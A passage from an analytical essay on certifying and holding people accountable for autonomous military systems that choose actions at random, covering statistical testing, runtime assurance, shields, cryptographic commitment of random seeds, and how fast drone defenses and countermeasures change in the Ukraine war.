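Without a fixed answer to compare with, much of the evidence has to be statistical. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

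Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. If each trial were a real twelve-minute flight around a depot, 30,000 trials would take 250 days of continuous flying, so most would have to be run in a simulator.

Random behavior makes this harder because the trials are divided among all the behaviors the system might select. The table shows what 30,000 trials without a failure establish about behaviors that the system selects at different frequencies.

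| How often the system draws the behavior | Expected appearances in 30,000 trials | Upper bound on the behavior's own failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 10% of the time | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% of the time | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1% of the time | 30 | about 10% |

Suppose the drone cuts straight across the depot on 1 percent of its laps instead of following the fence. Even after 30,000 laps without a crash, the shortcut might still cause a crash one time in a hundred, because only about 300 of those laps would have tested it. That would add only 1 in 10,000 to the crash rate per lap, which the commander may accept. The risk would be much less acceptable if the drone were armed, because the law applies to each attack, or if an intruder could show the drone something that made it take the shortcut more often.

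Testers can solve this by forcing the rare behavior during tests. Another 2,700 laps with the shortcut switched on would bring its total to 3,000 and lower the bound on its failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, for only 9 percent more testing. When testers later estimate the overall failure rate, they have to weight each behavior by how often it normally occurs. If 1 percent of forced shortcuts and 0.02 percent of ordinary laps ended in a crash, the overall rate would be 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.03 percent. The method assumes that forced shortcuts happen under the same conditions as those the drone selects itself. If the drone normally takes the shortcut only in fog, forcing it in sunshine gives little evidence of how often it would fail in normal use.

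All these figures depend on the trials resembling real use. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations, and repeating the same conditions many times would not adequately characterize a system. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that if developers train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe, tuning it to pass those tests can make it perform worse elsewhere.

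Ordinary trials are also a poor way to find the rare flaws that an enemy would seek out, as the Go attackers did. If a flaw appears in one ordinary run out of 100,000, then 30,000 such runs have a 74 percent chance of missing it. A failure rate of "below 1 in 10,000" therefore applies only to ordinary conditions.

### Certifying limits instead of actions

Engineers can avoid some of this testing by proving that certain outcomes can't happen, whatever the random policy chooses.

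#### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* adds a simple monitor and a backup controller, both of which engineers can fully verify, to a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. The monitor keeps checking whether the backup could still hold the machine within its limits, and switches control to the backup before that stops being possible.

Suppose the drone may not go more than 50 meters from the fence. It is flying straight outward at 10 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop, plus 2 meters if the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, so the monitor must take over at 38 meters. The calculation is the same whether a neural network, a coin flip or a person sent the drone outward, so the method suits random policies well.

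Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more elaborate version on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. Let x be the aircraft's current state, and let φ(θ, x) be the state it would reach after θ seconds under the backup controller. The function h is positive inside the limits and negative outside them. The function h_b does the same for a smaller region, such as level flight, where the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The monitor calculates:

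h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

If h_I is zero or more, the backup can still bring the aircraft to the smaller region within T seconds without breaking a limit on the way. As h_I approaches zero, the system gradually mixes the backup's commands into the pilot's. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and area, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time.

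A person, not an AI agent, was flying in those tests. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used runtime assurance to enforce position and speed limits on real drones flown by neural networks. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined runtime assurance with a learned controller in a simulation of the X-62A, and found that designing suitable backup controllers still needs significant research.

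The guarantee holds only if the model of the aircraft's motion is accurate, the sensors are accurate and the backup works. A gust stronger than the model allows for could carry the drone past 50 meters. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) notes that existing designs tend to intervene too early and can, in principle, still let a system break its limits. The monitor's reactions are also usually deterministic, so an enemy who learns what triggers the backup may be able to trigger it on purpose.

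Runtime assurance works best for things that a simple monitor can measure, such as height, speed and distance. It is much less useful for enforcing a rule against shooting civilians, because the monitor would need to recognize civilians, and software that could do that would be about as hard to verify as the software it was monitoring.

#### Probabilistic model checking

A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. It accounts for every possible path through the model, including paths too rare to appear in tests. For a small model, a person can do the calculation by hand.

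Take the simpler version of the depot drone, which flies between four corners three minutes apart and turns back at each with probability 0.3. Its rules say that it must pass every corner at least once every 20 minutes. After leaving the north corner, it turns back at the next one with probability 0.3 and returns after six minutes. Otherwise it reaches the far corner. From there, it flies to one of the corners beside the north one, then either carries on to the north corner with probability 0.7 or turns back to the far corner with probability 0.3. It can therefore return only after 6, 12, 18 or 24 minutes, and so on. The chance that it is still away after 18 minutes, and so breaks the 20-minute rule, is:

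0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063

The drone leaves the north corner about 50 times in a ten-hour night. With a 6.3 percent risk each time, the chance that it will break the rule there at least once is 1 − 0.937⁵⁰, or about 96 percent.

Such results are exact for the model but depend on its probabilities. If headwinds slow the drone or the generator's draws aren't independent, the real risk will be different. Nobody can calculate from first principles how often the camera will mistake a goat for a person, so testers have to estimate the rate from trials and put it into the model. Size is also a problem, because a model with 20 on/off features has about a million states and one with 40 has about a trillion.

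#### Shielding

A *shield* can fix the patrol by removing unsafe actions from the list before the drone draws one. After 15 minutes away from the north corner, the drone is always at one of the two corners beside it. If the shield forbids turning back from there, the drone will return at 18 minutes, and the chance of breaking the rule at the north corner falls from 6.3 percent to zero. A complete shield has to look ahead for all four corners at once.

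Designers can put the same kind of shield around a learned policy. Suppose that when the drone reaches the corner nearest the village, a neural network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to carrying on, 0.3 to turning back and 0.2 to crossing the road. The shield removes the crossing option and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. The drone then won't choose to cross the road, even if the network is impossible to understand.

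This proof assumes that the shield has the drone's correct position, that its model includes everything that might happen around the drone, and that at least one safe action always remains. The rescaling can also weaken the drone's protection against an enemy, because the new probabilities may not be the best mix for guarding the depot even if the original ones were. Designers should therefore account for the forbidden actions when first calculating the probabilities, instead of deleting those actions afterward.

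### Must a certified system be deterministic?

The case for allowing only deterministic systems rests largely on aviation's safety record. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI, no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. That record is weaker evidence that the requirements themselves were good. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings largely as its designers had specified.

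*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* treats neural networks as a departure from the deterministic model, but a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. It is hard to inspect because no requirement explains what each weight is for, so nobody can trace the network's response to a snow-covered fence post back to a decision someone made. A rule for turning back at random, by contrast, may be a few lines of code that anyone can check, but its output changes from run to run.

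The opposing view is that bounded randomness can be easier to certify than a deterministic neural network. Suppose a drone randomly picks one of eight fixed patrols before takeoff. Testers can examine each patrol as a deterministic system and check the random selection separately. Even a drone that makes a random choice at every corner is deterministic if the random number generator's seed counts as an input.

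The argument is convincing for a simple draw among options that engineers have already verified, but it gets weaker as the draws multiply. Eight patrols may need eight times as much testing as one. A drone that chooses between two directions at 20 corners has about a million possible paths, so testers have to rely on proofs that it stays within its limits. If a neural network also sets the probabilities, an inspector cannot trace the behavior or easily repeat it, and the case for deterministic systems is much stronger.

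Aviation regulators are working on the neural-network half of the problem. A joint European and American group has been developing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, with a target date of December 2026. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which developers design and validate the system, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it. The standard builds heavily on DO-178C, and Europe's aviation regulator is expected to accept it as a way of meeting its rules. The standard alone will probably not settle the matter. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient at all levels of risk, and that formal proofs, runtime monitoring and restrictions on design each meet only some of the objectives. Civil aviation also has little reason to certify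 deliberately random routes, since airliners don't need to hide their movements from other traffic.

### Current military practice

The Department of Defense has no equivalent of DO-178C for deliberately random weapons, but its recent guidance could accommodate them. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which checks whether AI-enabled and autonomous systems work in realistic conditions. Two guidebooks from 2025 cover earlier testing, during development. The one on autonomous systems, which is advisory, describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that works with any algorithm, however complex, that meets the wrapper's interface requirements.

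The same guidebook recommends *task-based certification*, in which a system earns permission for limited operations one task at a time, much as human trainees do. This suits a random policy because testers judge whether the system accomplished its task, not whether it followed one particular path. The guidebook also suggests that systems able to learn in the field could have significant advantages over static ones "that behave predictably in response to enemy actions", although it warns that learning can make a system forget earlier training.

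The most advanced public tests of learned controllers have used F-16s. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams moved from software simulations to tests with real hardware before flying the X-62A. At that time, its tests did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to direct the X-62A toward other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) counts 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that a parallel program tested safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays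 on board and can take back control with a switch.

These flights are far too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if 27 intercepts were independent trials and all went perfectly, the failure rate could still be about 10 percent. Flight tests are more useful for checking whether the simulator and the models behind the safety proofs match the real aircraft.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks American weapons tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, shows that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. A letter from two Democratic critics of the cuts, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), reports that the office's budget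 was cut by almost 80 percent and that its staff lost access to a central collection of test data for about two months.

Hegseth justified the order by citing redundant work, and his memo estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services run their own tests (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). But the later GAO audit found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route to the field. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace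 with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions.

A shortage of expert reviewers is likely to affect random systems more than most. A reviewer can check a fixed patrol by comparing two paths, but checking a random one requires finding out how often each behavior appeared, whether the trials were independent and what assumptions the safety proofs relied on. Outsiders also have less information, because by the end of July 2026 the testing office had removed all its public annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, describes lawmakers demanding an explanation.

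## Who is accountable for an action chosen at random?

A random system that has passed all its tests may still hurt somebody, and the injured person may want to know why. People decided to let the computer draw and chose what it could draw from, so "the computer drew it" is a poor answer. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argues that anyone reviewing a random process has to find out why it needed randomness and whether the draw served that purpose. Good reasons include keeping people from gaming a system, hiding secret information, as poker players do when they bluff, and sharing something scarce among people with equal claims. Whether any of these reasons applies depends on what the army leaves to chance.

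### What may an army leave to chance?

Random patrol times are the easiest to defend. Suppose an intruder kills a guard at the depot's fuel store on a night when the drone is at the ammunition store. The army can tell the guard's family that it had one drone for two stores, and that a fixed schedule would have told the intruder when to come. If the drone had always guarded the ammunition, the guard would have had no protection on any night. The family may also ask why the drone spent three nights out of four at the other store. The army based that proportion on the values it gave the two stores, and it has no good answer if it counted only the supplies and not the people guarding them.

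A drone's route can endanger civilians. Suppose an army randomly chooses which of two villages a supply drone will fly over, and the drone crashes into a house. If the two routes were equally dangerous to people on the ground, the army can say it shared the risk fairly because both villages faced the same chance of a crash. But if the drone could have flown over empty land, choosing fairly between the villages doesn't justify flying over either. The army needs a military reason for that, such as enemy gunners along the empty route.

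A system might also attack approved targets in random order, so that the crews of four rocket launchers can't tell which is next. The crews can't object to the order, since each launcher was a lawful target throughout. But soldiers hit by a rocket from the last launcher can object if their army knew that launcher was about to fire. Random order is therefore defensible among equally urgent targets. The system still has to check each target again just before firing, because a bus may stop beside the last launcher while the system is attacking the others.

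Randomizing the decision to use force at all is much harder to defend. Suppose an armed drone shoots, at random, 30 percent of the people it finds cutting a fence. The best argument for this is that a 30 percent risk of death may deter most intruders, while the drone kills fewer of them than one that always shoots. If the intruders are all enemy soldiers who are still fighting, the law of war doesn't require the army to treat them alike, so the army may spare some of them.

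A random number contains no information about the person at the fence, so it can't help justify shooting them. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so a drone that calculates a 70 percent chance that someone is a combatant isn't allowed to shoot 70 percent of the time. If the drone randomly spares an intruder who then kills a guard, the army would have to tell the guard's family that it could lawfully have stopped the attack but let a random number decide. An army that wants to kill fewer intruders can instead have the drone warn them and shoot only at soldiers who keep advancing, a rule it can explain to the families of both guards and intruders.

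A reasonable test for all four cases is whether the commander would be willing to order the action deliberately in the same circumstances. If not, the action should not be among the options.

### Responsibility for an option nobody picked

A commander can apply that test to each patrol on a short fixed list, but not to every path of a drone that chooses its direction at random at each corner. The commander instead approves a rule, such as staying within 50 meters of the fence, and may never have thought about the path that takes the drone low over a goatherd's hut. But the rule clearly allowed that path, so the commander could have foreseen that the drone might take it, though not when.

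Criminal law usually requires more than that. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque military AI, points out that the International Criminal Court sets a high threshold. An accused person who did not intend a result must have known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Suppose a harmful action has a 1 percent chance of being chosen each night. The commander can expect it not to happen on any given night, but the chance of it happening at least once in 500 nights is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. A prosecutor would want the court to consider the whole deployment, and the defense a single night.

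Randomness is still a weaker excuse than opacity. A commander who uses a neural network that nobody understands may truthfully say that its action was unforeseeable, but a designed random draw follows a list or rule with known probabilities. *Algorithmic fog of war* describes an American case in which a court convicted a trader, Michael Coscia, of manipulating markets with an algorithm, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that would do this. A written set of options and probabilities could similarly show what an army was prepared to let its drone do.

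The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. It doesn't fit the drone well, because a machine can't commit a crime. A commander who sends the drone out is responsible as the user of a weapon. But the doctrine does cover the drone's operators. If a technician keeps redrawing the drone's random action until it attacks a village, and the commander ignores the warning signs, the commander may be liable for the technician's crime.

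Some of the responsibility lies above the commander. William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume the systems their state issues them are lawful within the stated limits. If one of the permitted options was never lawful, the people who approved the system may be more to blame than the commander who used it. The state can owe compensation for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

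#### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by learning machines whose makers and users could not predict them well enough to deserve blame. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that using autonomous weapons was wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for any war crimes they committed, whether the programmer, the commander or the machine. The draft text in Geneva at least ruled out transferring responsibility to machines, as Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) noted with approval.

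The strongest argument for holding the commander accountable is that war has always involved chance. Shells scatter, and soldiers panic or misunderstand their orders, but commanders remain responsible for using both. *Algorithmic fog of war* gives the example of a missile that a gust of wind blows into an apartment instead of the military radio station next to it. Under most legal systems, the person who launched it still caused the damage if a reasonable person could have foreseen that result. A commander who has a system choose at random among known options is in much the same position.

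The comparison is convincing on causation, but a gunner would get rid of the scatter if possible, whereas the army adds the draw on purpose. The army therefore has to justify both the options and the decision to choose among them at random. A court can also question and punish soldiers, but not machines. Boothby adds that people's errors can be identified and learned from, while it may be impossible to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong inside an AI system. This is a serious objection to opaque software, but investigators can repeat a random draw exactly if the army has kept the right records, which can make the draw easier to examine than a soldier's memory.

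### How a draw can hide misconduct

Without those records, an investigator can do little more than run the software again. If the drone takes a certain path 1 percent of the time, 100 new runs have a 37 percent chance of never producing it. Even if the path does appear, that shows only that the drone could have chosen it that night. As Kroll and colleagues put it, if a coin lands heads 99 times out of 100, a single tails does not prove that someone cheated.

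Repeated abuse can look like chance too. Suppose the supply drone should fly over the east and west villages equally often, but an officer with a grudge sends it over the east village on 20 nights out of 30. A fair draw would produce at least 20 flights over the east village about 5 percent of the time, so if 50 honest depots used the same system, two or three of them would probably have a record that bad. If the officer kept up the same rate for 300 nights, the chance of a fair draw producing at least that many east flights would be less than one in 100 million, but the abuse would have gone on for most of a year.

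Cheating is also easy. An officer who wants an option with a 1 percent chance needs 100 draws on average, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second. The officer can keep the preferred result and delete the rest. Kroll and colleagues describe a subtler method, which is to look at the upcoming draws and reorder the decisions so that each gets a convenient one. They also cite an employee of an American lottery association who was convicted of installing software on the computer that drew the winning numbers and using it to buy winning tickets.

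A flawed design can also bias a random draw without any cheating. The 1969 lottery that selected Americans for military service by birthday was more likely to select people born in some months than in others. A commander who says "it was the draw" may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that the draw was fair.

### Committing to the draw in advance

Kroll and colleagues' remedy is to make all the random choices depend on one recorded seed, and to fix that seed in a way that nobody involved can control. Edward Felten, one of the article's authors, had earlier described a version for random airport searches in CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The depot could use the same method with the help of an inspector from outside the chain of command:

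1. Before the patrol, the army picks a long secret number, R, and sends the inspector a *cryptographic hash* of it. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to a long random number. The army also sends hashes of the software and of the file that sets the limits and probabilities.
2. The inspector then picks a random number, Q, and sends it to the army, which adds it to R to get the seed.
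3. The drone flies and records its sensor data, its commands and each draw. When it lands, the army sends the inspector a hash of this log.
4. If someone complains, the army gives investigators R, the log, the software and the settings. The investigators check that they match the hashes, recalculate the seed, and run the software again with the recorded inputs.

An example shows why the army can't choose the result. Suppose the seed is the last two digits of R + Q. The drone carries on at the first corner if the seed is from 00 to 69 and turns back if it is from 70 to 99. The army commits to R = 83, and the inspector then picks Q = 45. The sum is 128, so the seed is 28 and the drone carries on. To make it turn back, the army would have needed an R from 25 to 54, but it didn't know Q when it committed to R. The inspector didn't know R when picking Q, so neither side could choose the seed alone.

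A real R has to be much longer, because if it had only 32 binary digits, an enemy who intercepted the hash could try every possibility in less than a minute on a good graphics card. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the source of Q should be verifiable, unpredictable at the time of the commitment, and outside the control of anyone who might plausibly cheat. The organization that sets internet standards uses lottery results or stock prices to select committee members at random.

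The army also has to assign each draw to a particular patrol and decision beforehand, so that nobody can rearrange them. It has to report canceled patrols too, because otherwise an officer who dislikes tonight's route could blame the weather, ground the drone and hope for a better draw tomorrow.

If the replay matches the log, the recorded draw was genuine. If it doesn't, either someone changed the result or the records are incomplete. The army could also refuse to reveal R or claim to have lost it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then assume the worst, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

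#### Revealing old draws without revealing new ones

If one seed controls a month of patrols, revealing it after an accident on the third night would also reveal the patrols for the next 27 nights. Using a new seed each night avoids this but requires a new commitment every time. *CSAR*, by Backes, Druschel and colleagues, describes another solution, in which each draw comes from a number in a chain. The owner finds the next number by taking a cube root in modular arithmetic, which is practical only with a secret key. Others can check a revealed number by cubing it to get the one before, but they can't calculate later numbers.

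In their tests, producing a random number took less than 20 microseconds and checking it took less than 10, although they used a key length now considered too short. A captured drone that carried the secret key would expose all its future draws to the enemy, so the army should keep the key at the base and load only one flight's draws onto the drone.

#### Military versions

Before Kroll and colleagues wrote their article, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a similar way to seal records of attacks in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wanted to let a treaty organization check that a person had ordered each attack. The army would keep the full record, including video of the operator's hands on the controls. A "glass box", named for its public design, would store a hash of the record and the time of the command. The scheme doesn't cover random choices,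 but an army could add the seed to the record.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that the organization could pick attacks at random, or ones that looked suspicious, and request the records months later, when releasing them would no longer affect the fighting. Altmann expects the equipment to be cheap but says researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

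Arms control researchers have proposed related tools for nuclear weapons. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes how a state such as North Korea could commit to a complete list of its sensitive sites but reveal it in stages. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes using public random numbers to select missile silos that a state would then show to be empty. For software agents, *AUDITA* (2026) describes an audit record that includes the random seed and a hash of the model. These proposals use the same methods, but none of them tests a weapon that chooses its actions at random.

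### Secrecy and the limits of a replay

The records that investigators need are also valuable to an enemy. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that people who recover a downed drone may find flight logs, images and video. Enough logs from the depot drone would reveal its limits, its probabilities and its exploitable response to goats, even if every future draw stayed secret. Encryption and self-destruct devices can protect the logs, but they also hinder outside investigators, and a drone that destroys itself may also destroy the only record of its last attack. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station before impact, but this won't work if the enemy is jamming the radio.

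Secrecy also keeps victims from checking the army's account. In Felten's airport example, the authorities reveal their secret number at the end of each day, so any traveler can verify that the search was random. A villager whose house the supply drone hit can't do the same without the drone's software, settings and sensor data, which the army will not publish during a war. An inspector can check on the villager's behalf, but the villager has to trust the inspector.

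A *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could reduce the need for trust. Kroll and colleagues explain that an authority could use one to show that the software it had committed to produced the announced result from the inputs it had committed to, without disclosing either. They acknowledge that such methods can be inefficient for some applications. Proving every step of a large neural network would take far more computing than running it. The proof also can't show that the inputs were true, so it would still be valid if someone had wrongly marked the village as uninhabited on the drone's map.

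Most importantly, a replay can't show that the options were lawful. Kroll and colleagues call the consistent use of a rule fixed in advance "procedural regularity", but stress that it doesn't make the rule a good one. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools, including randomization, can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. For instance, the draw between the two villages might be fair even though the planners had left a third village off the list because its people shared the planners' ethnicity. To find that out, investigators would have to question the planners and look at the options they rejected, which aren't in the drone's log.

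## Does rapid updating remove the weakness?

Another way to protect a system is to change its policy before an enemy can use what they have learned about it. If the depot drone's software changes every week, an intruder who needs ten days to find a flaw will not finish studying any version before it is replaced. This works only if each update removes whatever the enemy was relying on, which many updates fail to do.

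### Ways to change a policy

An army can change the drone's behavior in at least four ways:

- In a scheduled software update, engineers rewrite some of the rules and install the new version on every drone, perhaps on the first of each month.
- In retraining, developers add recordings of recent encounters to the training data, such as the nights when the drone chased a goat, and train its neural network again.
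- In switching, the army prepares and tests several policies in advance, then changes from one to another on a schedule or when the enemy seems to have adapted.
- In learning during a mission, the drone adjusts its own behavior in flight.

Switching is quick because the army has already done the testing, but switching at the wrong moment can make performance worse. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a simulated chase in which the pursuer has several policies, each trained to beat one type of evader. Using the matching policy raised the win rate by 32 percent on average. But when the pursuer learned the evader's type only late in the chase, switching to the matching policy did worse than another method, probably because each policy had trained from the start of a chase and a late switch put it in unfamiliar positions.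 The depot drone could avoid this by switching only between flights.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns during use by taking the record of earlier hands as an input. If an opponent bets too aggressively, the agent can adjust within the same session, before any engineer has looked at the games.

### A race between updates and exploits

Suppose the army updates the drone every U days, and the enemy needs D days to find an exploit in each new version. The drone is then exposed for this share of the time:

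(U − D) / U if U is greater than D, and 0 otherwise

If the drone is updated every 30 days and the enemy's search takes ten days, the drone is exposed for 20 days out of 30, or two thirds of the time. Updating every 15 days cuts that to a third, and updating every 7 days cuts it to zero, because each update comes before the enemy can finish a search.

That zero depends on every search taking exactly ten days. If the enemy has the same chance of succeeding each day and needs ten days on average, some searches will succeed on the first or second day. Weekly updates then leave the drone exposed about 28 percent of the time.

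The calculation also assumes that each update closes the old exploit and forces the enemy to start again. Suppose only one weekly update in four changes the part of the software that the enemy is studying, while the others correct maps or fix the battery display. The enemy then has to start again only every 28 days, and the drone is exposed for 18 of them, or 64 percent of the time, which is only slightly less than with monthly updates.

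The enemy may also be able to adapt an old attack after an update instead of developing a new one. In the Go experiments, further training revived an attack that a defense had stopped. If an intruder can adapt an old exploit in three days, weekly updates leave the drone exposed for four days out of seven.

### How fast weapons change in Ukraine

Ukrainian government researchers who take apart recovered Russian weapons estimated that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three months (Laichter, 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*). By the simple formula, Russian drones should never be exposed.

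Yet Ukraine stops most of the Shahed-type drones that Russia calls Gerans and uses for long-range attacks. According to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), it intercepted 89 percent of the conventional ones that month. A modification usually defeats only some of the defenses. A new navigation system may make a jammer useless, but a gun or an interceptor drone can still hit the target.

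Navigation has changed especially quickly. Ukraine jams the satellite signals that Russian drones use to navigate. In September, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the drones would soon carry 20-element antennas designed to resist jamming. In October, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) described drones that can navigate by stored pictures of the ground. Later that month, Laichter's researchers were examining a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which might keep a drone on course without satellites. All three reports appeared within six weeks, but finding a part in a wreck does not show that Russia can fit it to thousands of drones.

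#### The jet-powered drones

Russia's switch to jet engines had a larger effect. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine scaled up its interceptor drones in the spring, destroying more than 3,500 Russian drones with them by May. Russia responded with faster drones. The table's launch figures come from *A war of drones* for June and July and from UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold* for August. The interception rates come from *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026), which compiles them from official and other reports.

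| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 350 | 50–60% over the summer |
| July | about 1,500 | 50–60% over the summer |
| August | about 2,800 | 50–60% over the summer |
| October | not given separately | 66% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% |

Muchitsch calculates that at the summer's rates, between 450 and 563 of the jet drones launched in the November week would have escaped interception, instead of 255. Ukraine had therefore cut each jet drone's chance of escaping by about half in roughly five months. But Russia was also launching far more of them than in June, and Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that only about 70 of the other drones got past the defenses that week. These figures come from the Ukrainian military, and a single week can be unusual. The figures also reflect changes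 in factories, crews and aircraft together, so they are only indirect evidence of how quickly an army can update a drone's software.

#### Radio links and fixed responses

The radio links of small front-line drones are a closer match. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes how Russian jammers used to bring down large numbers of these drones by drowning out the pilot's commands. In spring 2024, Ukraine began large-scale use of new software that encrypted the links and changed channels automatically. The jamming stopped bringing the drones down, so Russian forces began jamming the video that pilots steer by. Video jamming remains a problem two years later.

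Frequency changes also follow a rule, because the drone and its pilot have to switch together. Schwennesen notes in *Eyewitness to war* that an enemy could in theory use the pattern to send false signals, although Russian forces have been better at filling many frequencies with noise.

Some updates do make an enemy's earlier work obsolete. A drone that trails a fiber-optic cable to its pilot has no radio link to jam, so an enemy who has spent months improving a jammer has to start on a different approach. The drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, however. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 percent.

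When a system's response stays fixed, soldiers find it. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer whose unit noticed that some Russian drones, when jammed, fly back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit switches its jammer on and off so that the drone flies back and forth until it runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit could also send a false command to reconnect, which made drones disconnect from their real operator and fall to the ground.

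Estimates of Ukraine's update speed vary widely. Schwennesen and colleagues cite one manufacturer who said in 2025 that the cycle from battlefield experience to improved design averaged six months, and another who says Ukrainian firms revise their products weekly. Both could be right if most weekly revisions are small. In that case, six months may be the more realistic value of U in the race calculation.

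#### An uncertain software upgrade

Software changes may have quickly made Russia's Iskander ballistic missile harder to intercept. The American Patriot system, which Ukraine uses against it, calculates where to meet an incoming missile. In May 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman explained that maneuvers in flight make that point harder to predict, according to TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. OSW, a Polish research center, relayed a press report that the share of ballistic missiles intercepted fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September.

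RUSI's *Iskander* urges caution with such averages. From June to September 2025, Ukraine intercepted 67 of 179 Iskanders and similar North Korean missiles, but 52 of those interceptions came in just six engagements, and in 36 of 50 attacks it intercepted none, so one good or bad night can change a monthly rate sharply. RUSI considers it plausible that the missiles have better decoys, which could involve new software, and a steeper flight path, but it finds no conclusive evidence for either.

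### Forgetting old defenses

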